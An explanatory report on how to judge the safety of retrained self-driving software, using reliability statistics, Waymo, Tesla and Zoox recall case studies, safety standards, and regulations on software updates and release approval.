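Some engineers expect the crash rate to fall as developers find and fix faults, so they fit a falling curve, called a reliability growth model, instead of assuming a constant rate. In a common version, the power law, the expected number of failures in the first t miles is a·t^b. If b is below 1, failures become rarer as the miles accumulate. Engineers can extend the fitted curve to forecast later failures.

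Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, tried this on Waymo's test cars in San Francisco. They used disengagements reported to California's regulator, which are occasions when a test driver or the system itself ended automated driving. For one group of cars that entered service between December 2020 and November 2021, disengagements due to software became more frequent at first, then fell sharply after about six months. The power law can't describe a rise followed by a fall, and it fitted so poorly that they ruled out using it for forecasts.

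Disengagements caused by perception errors, in which the sensors or their software misjudged an object, showed no such improvement. Their rate levelled off after about 100 days, and when measured by distance, it increased in cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles.

Jäger and colleagues had no information on software versions, so they assumed that all the cars in the group ran the same version and received any updates together. They suggest that version data would allow a better analysis. When they later compared Waymo's driverless crashes with those of human ride-hail drivers, they assumed a constant crash rate over nearly two years, although their own disengagement data give some reason to doubt this.

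Even a growth model that fits well wouldn't prove that the next release is safe, because it describes the usual result of an update, and a safety claim also has to allow for unusual results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider growth models valuable for planning, such as predicting how many disengagements a test programme will have, but not for safety claims. In the eleven-release example, a growth curve fitted to the first ten releases would predict a rate of 0.5 or less for the eleventh and would be wrong by a factor of ten.

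Like minor crashes, disengagements are also a poor guide to deaths.

Zhao and colleagues say an assessor should allow for a different failure rate after certain changes, including thorough retraining of a machine-learning component. They give one possible reason to treat the rate as constant through smaller changes, which is that a separate safety system may prevent most crashes whatever the network does. But they add that retraining changes the failures the safety system has to catch, as Terrosi and colleagues found in simulation. An earlier study found that accident rates for automated vehicles looked constant over time, but Zhao and colleagues don't think such a finding is enough to justify assuming a constant rate.

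### A good record as evidence about the developer

The best argument for a long record is that it tests the company's release process. If dozens of releases have had few crashes between them, the next will probably have few as well. Waymo argues similarly that good results on the road build confidence that its approval process will give similar results in new areas.

In this argument, each release's crash rate is a random draw from the rates that the process tends to produce, and the pooled rate estimates their average. If the process stays the same, the pooled rate is the right figure for predicting total deaths over the next dozen releases, even if one of them is bad. A regulator deciding whether to let a company operate for two more years could reasonably use it.

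For a particular release, the spread of rates matters as well as the average. Let M be the miles in the record, λ the average crash rate and c the standard deviation of the releases' rates divided by their average. If the record covers many releases, it predicts the next release's rate about as precisely as

1 / (1/M + c²λ)

miles driven by that release itself. If all releases are equally safe, c is 0 and every old mile counts in full. The table applies the formula to Waymo's injury crashes and to deaths in the example of the eleven releases, where c is 142%.

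| Record | Worth with no spread | With a spread of 25% | With a spread of 142% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's injury crashes: 0.67 per million miles over 271 million miles | 271 million miles | 22 million | 0.7 million |
| Deaths in the example: 0.91 per 100 million miles over 198 million miles | 198 million miles | 178 million | 43 million |

With a spread of 25% between releases, Waymo's whole record would be no better for estimating the next release's injury rate than roughly six weeks of driving with that release. With the same spread, the old miles would keep 90% of their value as evidence about deaths. This is because deaths are so rare that chance causes most of the uncertainty, and differences between releases add relatively little.

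But a developer can measure the spread only for fairly frequent events. With about 16 injury crashes per release, a spread of 25% would double the variance of the counts, which could become visible after about ten releases. Deaths in the example average 0.16 per release, so the data could not distinguish a spread of 25% from one of 142%, and the share of the old evidence that survives could be nine-tenths or a fifth. Waymo and Tesla could at least publish injury crashes and miles by release, which would let outsiders estimate the spread for those crashes.

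The argument also requires the next release to come from the same process as the earlier ones. A routine retraining with somewhat more data may qualify. A release with a new architecture, training method or set of sensors is harder to include, because no earlier release shows the effect of that kind of change. The test suite, the staged rollout and the people who approve releases may stay the same, but engineers built those checks around the mistakes of earlier networks.

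Tesla's move to end-to-end driving on highways is a rare chance to test whether a good safety record persists after such a change. The highway rate of major collisions was 0.10 per million miles in the first ten months of 2024, when most highway miles were driven using the older code, and 0.12 in the same months of 2025. Although the cars drove 1.2 billion highway miles in 2025, the 2024 rate is based on only 29 collisions, so the 95% interval for the change is wide, from a 21% fall to a 75% rise. This is reasonable evidence that the switch didn't double the rate of major collisions while drivers were supervising. It can't show how many new mistakes those drivers corrected, or whether the switch changed the risk of death.

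## Recalls and faults tied to software updates

Waymo and Tesla don't publish crash rates by release, but American recall filings sometimes identify the release in which a fault appeared. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a Part 573 report with NHTSA. According to an NHTSA statement quoted by InsideEVs, the company must file even when it fixes the defect with an over-the-air update. A robotaxi recall therefore often describes software that the cars no longer run.

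Recall filings can help show whether an update introduced a fault or the fault had been there for years, and whether the repair worked. If an update introduced it, the earlier safety record may have been accurate for the old release but didn't apply to the new one. If the fault was always there, the record was incomplete even for the old release, because the earlier driving had never exposed it.

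None of the recalls below concerns a single end-to-end network. Waymo's design is closer to a chain of trained models. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes software that predicts what other cars will do and plans a path from those predictions. The Tesla recalls are from 2021 and 2022, before Tesla introduced an end-to-end network to customers' cars in version 12.

### Waymo and the school buses

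American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports about an incident in Atlanta. The Austin school district documented 19 more violations. In one, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

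Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a software update caused the fault. Waymo's cars already had a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo stated that this behaviour appeared only with the August release.

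An update to one part of the system had therefore made an unchanged part behave badly. Waymo didn't say whether the update involved retraining a network, but retraining a prediction model could cause the same kind of fault.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known incident came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the fault, but it knew of 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

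The August release had passed Waymo's checks and completed several weeks of limited use. Either the tests didn't include a car waiting long enough at a school bus, or they did and the new software passed. Since the fault caused no collisions, even a separate crash rate for each release wouldn't have revealed it.

The August release failed where the old one had succeeded, so the subset argument does not hold for this update. The no-worse-than claim could still be true if the new predictions prevented more crashes than the school bus fault would eventually have caused.

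### Whether the school bus repair worked

In early December 2025 Waymo said its updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. By then the whole fleet had had the correction for 18 days. At the earlier rate of 12 citations in 51 days, Waymo would have expected about four citations in 18 days. By the zero-crash formula, 18 days without a citation would show only that the new rate was below three per 18 days, a reduction of at least about 30%. Even that overstates the evidence, because schools were closed for Thanksgiving during part of the period. Waymo may have had stronger evidence from simulation, but its driving record couldn't yet support the claim.

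Austin's school district reported five violations after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new software, since the rollout took until 17 November.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's remedy was adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA said that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, but kept the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

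According to the Austin school district, only five of the violations it counted came after Waymo's assurance. NHTSA's Tanya Topka had already cited 19 violations in an email to Waymo on 24 November 2025 (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Press accounts have confused this timing. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reported that all 19 came after the update.

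The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose Waymo's cars passed ten stopped school buses a week during the nine school weeks before the repair was complete, and three a week during the 35 or so school weeks after it. Then 105 of the 195 incidents would have come after the repair, even though it had cut the weekly rate by 70%. Growth in the fleet would raise the later share further. To judge the repair, outsiders would need to know, for each period, how many incidents occurred and how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus.

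At least one of the later incidents also had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A driverless Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a prompt to a remote worker in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

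The November correction stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way. It may have worked as intended and still left the January incident possible. Before claiming that a problem is solved, a developer therefore has to test the behaviour, in this case stopping and staying stopped, as well as the cause that engineers found.

Zoox had a similar experience with cars that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists 62 such crossings between late August and early December 2025. The causes included mislabelled double-parked vehicles, sudden changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. An update on 7 November addressed only some of these causes, so Zoox released another on 19 December. After the first update, the software could have passed every test for one of the causes while the cars continued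 to cross lane lines for other reasons.

### Other faults that arrived with a release

Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3 is an older and simpler case. Tesla sent it to early-access customers late on Saturday 23 October 2021, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, and problems appeared the next morning. Some cars gave false collision warnings or braked hard for no reason. Tesla removed the release and sent out a corrected one. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles, according to Justia's *TESLA MODEL Y 2021*, and Gizmodo reported that Tesla knew of no crashes.

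According to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*, the problem began when a car woke from certain standby modes that put one of its chips into a low-power state. A communication failure then made the neural networks on that chip run irregularly. The software sometimes calculated negative speeds for other vehicles, which triggered emergency braking. A developer who tested only the networks, on recorded video in a data centre, would have missed this fault. Evidence about a network's weights is therefore not enough to support a release, because the same weights can give different results when the surrounding software changes.

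The 10.3 fault was frequent and obvious, so Tesla found it within hours. The school bus fault took weeks to find because it appeared in only one kind of encounter.

Sometimes a developer introduces the recalled behaviour on purpose. On 20 October 2020, Tesla released software that let cars in its FSD beta roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla decided to disable the function in January 2022 after two meetings with NHTSA, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*. A regression test wouldn't have caught this, because the cars were behaving as Tesla intended.

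It is less clear whether an update introduced the fault behind a 2025 Zoox recall. On 8 April that year, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blamed an overconfident prediction. When another car edged out of a driveway and stopped, the software could still predict with high confidence that the car would keep going, and so plan a path that left no time to react. The recall covers release 24.32, from August 2024, and later affected releases. This suggests that the fault arrived with 24.32, but Zoox didn't explain what had changed.

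If the fault did arrive then, it went unrepaired for eight months. Engineers introduced a correction on 11 April 2025, three days after the crash, and all the vehicles had it by 17 April. Those six days were long enough to test the correction thoroughly on cars edging out of driveways, but too short to gather much new evidence about anything else the update might have changed.

### Faults that had been there for years

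Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones covers 3,871 vehicles and all their software from March 2022 to May 2026. The cars could enter closed construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software either failing to recognise the zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The report doesn't link the fault to any particular release.

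The operational profile was no longer stationary, because Waymo's cars had begun driving on freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides only in late 2025, according to *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*. Its long record on city streets was therefore almost no evidence about how the cars would handle closed freeway lanes, even if the software had stayed exactly the same.

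Waymo's first attempt to stop its cars entering closed sections of freeway did not prevent further incidents. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo then suspended freeway service and began updating the software on 16 June. Freeway driving resumed nine days later.

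Twelve of these thirteen incidents happened on two days. They weren't independent, because a single badly handled closure can affect every car that reaches it.

Waymo's recall over flooded roads also goes back to March 2022. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a 40-mile-an-hour road detected deep water, slowed down and drove in anyway (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from using faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. A month later, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo explained that the roads there had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any warning (Quartz, 2026).

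Unlike retraining, this interim repair restricted where the cars could drive without changing how they drove, so most of the old safety evidence still applied to the remaining roads. But it relied on predicting floods, because a car that met unexpected water would still respond as before.

Zoox's smoke recall of July 2026 is based on a single incident. On 20 June an empty robotaxi entered the scene of a fire through heavy smoke, braked hard and stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles and the software they had used since 23 April. Zoox found no other such event and didn't attribute the fault to a new release. 23 April may just be the date that version entered service, and earlier versions might have done the same in smoke that thick.

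The table shows how far each company traced its fault to a release.

| Fault | Software covered by the recall | Traced to a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo: passing school buses | August to November 2025 | Yes, with an explanation |
| Tesla: false emergency braking | One version, October 2021 | Yes, with an explanation |
| Tesla: rolling through stop signs | From October 2020 | Yes, introduced on purpose |
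| Zoox: misjudging a car in a driveway | August 2024 to April 2025 | First affected release named, no explanation |
| Zoox: crossing lane lines | March to December 2025 | No |
| Zoox: driving into smoke | April to July 2026 | No |
| Waymo: freeway construction zones | March 2022 to May 2026 | No |
| Waymo: flooded roads | March 2022 to April 2026 | No |

A "No" doesn't rule out an update as the cause. Engineers would have to test earlier releases in the same situation to find out, and a company has little reason to do that once it has fixed the fault.

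### Why recalls don't give a failure rate

This table doesn't show that about half of serious faults come from updates, or that any particular share of updates does harm. Companies don't file a recall when an update goes well, when nobody notices a fault, or when they consider a fault too minor to be a safety defect. The companies here also don't publish how many releases they shipped in these years, so outsiders can't calculate what share led to a recall.

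Recall filings also come long after the software releases they concern. Waymo filed the school bus recall 16 weeks after the faulty release. Its May 2025 recall, for software that could let a car hit roadway barriers, covered only versions before the release of 7 November 2024 (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). The corrected software was therefore six months old when the public learned of the recall. A fleet that updates every six weeks could have had four more releases in that time, so the absence of a recall is weak evidence that the current release is safe.

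For an assessor estimating φ, the recalls are most useful as a check on the tests. Waymo could rerun its August 2025 test suite on the school bus release to find out why the suite missed the fault. But to estimate how often the suite misses faults, Waymo would also have to count the bad release candidates it rejected, which never appear in a filing.

Waymo's engineers could trace the school bus fault to a change in prediction and correct it by changing a priority. In an end-to-end network, they might find no separate prediction or priority to adjust. They would probably have to retrain the network, so the repair would need even more evidence than Waymo's did.

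Regressions in Tesla's end-to-end releases are hard to establish from outside the company. The driver who reported that version 14.3.7 failed to stop at a railway crossing may have found a new fault or one that earlier releases shared. Telling which would require testing the previous release at the same crossing with the same signals, and owners can't choose which version their car runs.

Openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, is a better source of evidence than recalls. Its developers retrain its driving models in public and sometimes revert to an earlier one. Outsiders can run both models on the same recording to see whether a failure is new. They could also count the reverts as a share of all model changes, which would give the kind of rate that recalls can't provide. That rate would be an imperfect measure of safety, because developers may revert a model for uncomfortable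 braking as well as for a danger, and a dangerous model that nobody complains about stays in use.

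## What standards, regulators and developers accept after a change

A developer that retrains a network has to find out whether anyone outside the company must approve the new release, and whether the record of earlier releases counts as evidence for it. Vehicle laws deal mainly with approval, and technical standards mainly with evidence. A company may therefore be free to install a release even though, under the strictest standard, none of the mileage from earlier releases would count.

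### Proven in use

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, lets engineers cite a record of past operation as "proven in use" evidence. According to Salako and colleagues, the record must come from an identical system under identical conditions. A retrained network is not identical to its predecessor, so its usable mileage starts again at zero. Moving an unchanged network to a new city would also reset the mileage.

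Salako and colleagues see a reasonable case that the all-or-nothing rule is too strict, because a small change makes the old record less relevant but not worthless. They find discarding that record most troubling where the required reliability is very high, because even the full record is usually too short there. Their no-worse-than claim would give the old record partial credit instead.

ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, is slightly more lenient. Its proven-in-use argument can cover a part that is identical to one already on the road or has much in common with it. If that earlier part's record is good enough, the developer may skip some of the usual development and testing steps. After a change, the developer has to analyse whether the record still applies.

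For functions at the most demanding safety level, the record must show with 70% confidence that incidents that could endanger people occur less than once per billion hours. Using 30% instead of 5% in the zero-crash formula gives ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2, so the part needs 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A brake component in ten million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, accumulates that many hours in about five months. The hypothetical fleet that drives 3 million miles a week would need about 190 years at 25 miles an hour. The rule suits mass-produced parts that stay the same for a long time. After a retraining, a developer could still use it for the car's brakes and steering motors, but not for the network.

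### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. A developer may cite miles from an earlier release but has to argue that they are relevant to the new one, and an independent assessor reviews the argument.

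The developer must also keep updating the safety case with data from the road, using safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. For the claim that a car stops for school buses, the indicator could be the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters. If that number exceeds its limit, the developer has to treat the claim as doubtful until engineers have corrected the car or the argument.

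Indicators help most when they give warning before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested some on data from an American study of human drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The best was the distance to the vehicle in front, which would distinguish a randomly chosen crash from a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But that result comes from human mistakes, and a retrained network might keep longer distances yet misjudge cyclists more often. The indicator would then improve even though the driving had become more dangerous.

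### What the law requires

The table lists the regimes roughly from strictest to most flexible. None of them gives a fixed weight to miles driven by earlier releases, and none appears to forbid a company from citing those miles. Level 3 systems drive by themselves but may prompt a person to take over, while Level 4 systems don't need a person to take over within their operating domain, the roads and conditions they are designed for.

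| Rules | What a retrained release needs | Role of earlier mileage |
|---|---|---|
| China, Level 3 and above | Approval from the industry ministry | No fixed credit |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Notice if the approved details change; the authority may require an extension or a new approval | Company reports data from use |
| UN Regulation 171, driver assistance | Extension or new approval if the change affects what the authority approved | Company reports data from use |
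| UN Regulation 156, software updates | Internal assessment and records for every update | None, since it covers the update process |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Not yet in force; treatment of updates still under discussion | Can support the safety case |
| Britain | Detailed rules left to secondary legislation | Government monitors safety in use |
| California | Approval for a new operating domain or vehicle; generally none for a release within them | Applicants summarise their test mileage |

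Since 2022 China's industry ministry has required manufacturers to file over-the-air updates before sending them out. An update to automated driving at Level 3 or above also needs the ministry's approval. A driver-assistance update needs only a filing, which must include test results if the update affects safety performance. A mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721, will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

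Requiring approval for every release lets officials ask for evidence, but doesn't itself produce any. When the developer applies, the new network has driven only a few miles, regardless of whether the developer or a regulator decides to release it. Waiting for approval can also leave cars driving with a known fault for longer.

The EU, Japan, Britain and many other countries apply UN vehicle regulations, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Regulation 156 covers later changes to the vehicle's software. To get approval, the manufacturer must submit a Certificate of Compliance for its update management system, according to the copy of the regulation on Glama. The certificate covers the company's procedures, not any particular release. For each update, the manufacturer assesses and records whether it affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer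 applies for an extension or a new approval; otherwise, the records are enough.

The manufacturer is therefore the first to judge its own retraining. Adjusting a parking display clearly does not change the approved steering system. It is hard to say the same of new weights for the network that steers the car, but a company could argue that the car still meets every requirement it met before.

This judgement also affects the data available to outsiders. Under Regulation 156, approved software has an identification number that must change when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. If a retraining leads to neither, two networks with different weights can share a number, and a researcher who sorted crashes by that number would group crashes from both networks together.

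GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add software identification and update rules to thirteen UN regulations. Manufacturers would have to tell test bodies which hardware and software affect a system's performance. They could also seek separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already on the road, avoiding repeat tests where possible. The responsible working party discussed the plan in September 2026 and will return to it at its next session.

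Regulation 171 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Manufacturers must monitor these systems in use and report to the approval authority. The authority approves the software for use with a supervising driver, so its approval is weak evidence that a later release can drive safely alone.

### The new UN regulation

The UN's vehicle forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel global technical regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

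Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July and gave them six months to do so.

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the new rules rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. A developer can therefore argue that miles driven before retraining still count as evidence, and the authority must judge that argument without an agreed scale.

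The drafters have left the hardest questions about retraining for a second phase. The work list for that phase includes "system updates and thresholds" and end-to-end AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the working group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Japan has suggested first identifying the problems specific to end-to-end systems, then discussing requirements for them, and only then amending the text. It is concerned that outsiders can see little of how the network makes decisions, and that after an accident it is hard to reproduce a failure or find its cause.

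The Netherlands made a more specific proposal in October 2026. Companies would run an AI management system covering training data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. Authorities would regulate those processes instead of approving each updated model. This would suit a fleet that updates every six weeks. But a well-run process can still produce an unsafe network, so authorities would need some evidence that companies' tests catch dangerous changes.

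### Better than a human, or better than the last release

Regulators also have to choose what to compare a new release with. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two possible standards. One is a positive risk balance, which it defines as a lower risk of injury and death than with a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. The other, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing or previous ones.

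Suppose the old release causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles and the new one 0.8. The new release is four times as deadly, so it fails GAMAB, but it is safer than American drivers, whose rate is about 1.09. GAMAB protects the public from losing safety it already has. GAMAB is also harder to apply, because the developer has to compare two very small death rates.

Current rules mostly use human driving as the safety standard. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both the EU rules and UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, use this baseline. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft guidance on Regulation 185 uses almost the same phrase.

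The EU rules also give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the zero-crash formula, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles an hour, the hypothetical fleet would need almost five years to drive those hours, far longer than one release stays in use.

The rules, which EUR-Lex publishes in a version consolidated in March 2026, also require a safety management system, traffic scenarios for testing and reports of data from vehicles in use. These reports could help an authority decide how far to trust miles driven on earlier software, especially if companies had to break them down by software release. The International Organization for Standardization is drafting *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, which recommends practices for assessing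 automated vehicles after deployment. It would be a natural place for a rule on pooling data from different software versions.

California's permits mainly cover where and how a company operates. In a letter to the state's utilities commission, Waymo cites a 21 November 2025 approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for its current operating domain, and says the DMV also approved its new vehicle platform. A retrained network can therefore enter service in San Francisco with less outside review than an unchanged network would need to enter a new area. The evidence on forgetting and newly broken cases suggests that retraining could easily be the riskier change.

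American companies need no federal approval for a release, but they must recall vehicles with safety defects. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed chapters on safety cases and on improvements after deployment. It is taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### How Waymo approves a release

Where the law leaves the decision to the company, its internal rules matter most. Waymo says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready. Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo ties each approval to a specific configuration of hardware and software, in a given vehicle and for a given use. A new release needs its own approval, although Waymo can reuse some data from earlier releases.

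One of the twelve criteria compares the release's predicted collision rate with a human benchmark and with earlier releases. Waymo looks for continuous improvement and tries to link changes in the rate to particular engineering work. Engineers can often explain such a link when the change is to conventional code. If they retrain a network with added cyclist footage, they may see fewer simulated collisions with cyclists, but a new random seed could have produced part of the gain. Training several networks on the same data with different seeds would help them estimate how much of the gain came from the footage.

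Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower the bar for a release people are eager to ship. It doesn't publish the targets in the paper. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators need to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. They also say that nobody can yet combine all the risks of such a complex system into one number. Waymo's final decision is therefore a judgement across the criteria, and outsiders can't check the result or how much weight Waymo gives to miles driven before the change.

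Waymo's safety case is an argument that the release review process, applied consistently, will keep the risk acceptable at launch and through later releases. Its writers are on a separate team from the people who run the process, partly to reduce confirmation bias. Because the central argument is about the process, it still holds after a retraining, but it is only as strong as the evidence that the process catches bad releases.

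Not every change goes through the same review. Future Transport News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles* describes Waymo's method as applying to new areas, new platforms and "major software upgrades", while Waymo has referred to safety-relevant updates. Both categories are hard to apply to a trained network because even a small adapter can do serious damage.

### An assurance case for Wayve

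*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies a general safety-case framework to Wayve's end-to-end system. One co-author works at Wayve. The framework divides the system's life into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, and these into fifteen stages. For each stage, it examines the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation involved, and how each has been checked. A complete case has at least 150 parts.

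Change management is one of the fifteen stages. After a change, the developer assesses its impact, runs regression tests, verifies and validates the system again, records the new configuration, updates the safety case and informs the people affected. These steps are sensible, and unlike under the proven-in-use rule, the developer can keep some of the evidence from before the change.

The framework does less to define a good result. In the impact assessment, the claim that the company's technique is appropriate rests on a document describing the technique, which is audited against industry standards. A company could pass the audit with a well-documented technique that misses most dangerous changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their current measures are qualitative and "insufficient to support the argument of complex evidence", and they plan to look for quantitative ones.

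Methods for assessing the impact of a change include hazard analysis, use cases and functional decomposition. In functional decomposition, engineers break a system into functions and identify which ones the change affects. Engineers can list driving functions such as giving way and keeping in lane, but no part of Wayve's network corresponds to just one of them.

### Change-impact analysis when every weight changes

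An impact analysis can't narrow the testing after a retraining, so engineers have to rerun the whole regression suite. But it can still identify which evidence in the safety case depends on the network's weights. Evidence that the car gives way to pedestrians depends on them, while evidence about how quickly the brakes respond to a command, the range of the lidar or the training of remote staff does not. Evidence about a safety monitor partly depends on them, because the monitor will respond to the same danger as before but the car may now get into different dangers. If developers label each piece of evidence in this way, they will know which parts a retraining has put in doubt.

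For the driving itself, engineers have to reverse the usual order and test before they analyse the impact of the change. They can group the divergences from a log replay and trace each group to the hazards it could affect. Divergences that cluster at railway crossings, for example, roughly mark the boundary of the change. If the divergences are everywhere, the release is effectively a new driver, and most of the old driving evidence needs fresh support.

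A description of the new training data is also useful, but only for deciding what to test first, since the stationary-traffic update in *ContinualDrive* made driving worse in other situations. Replay can help show whether an update is small enough for engineers to order the tests by their old margins, as Bombarda and colleagues propose. The team's own description of the update as a small fix is not enough to establish that.

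### Approving the retraining procedure in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical devices whose software learns. If every retraining needed a new application, makers would update less often and patients might miss improvements. The FDA therefore lets a maker include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again.

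In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. The updates can't change the device's intended use. If an update fails the agreed tests, the maker can't release it under the plan, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

The maker of software that detects eye disease in photographs might plan to retrain it for new cameras and promise to release an update only if it still finds at least a stated share of cases. If the test uses 1,000 photographs from patients who have the disease and the true detection rate is 90%, the measured rate will usually be within two percentage points of the true rate. The test directly measures what matters, which is how often the software finds the disease, and the maker can repeat it for every update.

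A plan for a driving network could have the same form. It might allow retraining on more data but exclude a new architecture, new sensors or a new operating domain. Each retrained network would have to pass a hidden test suite, a comparison with the old release and a staged rollout, with limits fixed in advance. But none of these tests measures deaths directly, so the authority would need good evidence that they reject networks that would kill more people.

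Small weaknesses in the tests add up over many releases. If one candidate in ten is more dangerous than its predecessor and the tests catch 80% of those, a year with nine releases has about an 18% chance of including at least one harmful release. If the tests catch 99%, the chance falls to about 1%.

To show with 95% confidence that the tests miss fewer than 1% of harmful candidates, the developer would need to test about 300 harmful networks and catch them all. Few developers have that many real examples. They could make some on purpose, for instance by leaving cyclists out of the training data, but these would only include faults the engineers had thought of.

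The plan would also have to limit the harm from a release that passes by mistake. The authority could cap the early mileage of each new release and require the company to go back to the previous one if near misses exceeded a set limit.

Approving a procedure makes old mileage more useful, because every release produced by that procedure is evidence about what the authority approved. The hypothetical fleet could reach 275 million miles in 92 weeks, with about fifteen releases. If nobody died, the authority would have 95% confidence that the average death rate across those releases, weighted by mileage, was below the human rate. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only about a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, so the authority would often have to wait longer. During that time, it would depend on the tests to stop any single bad release.
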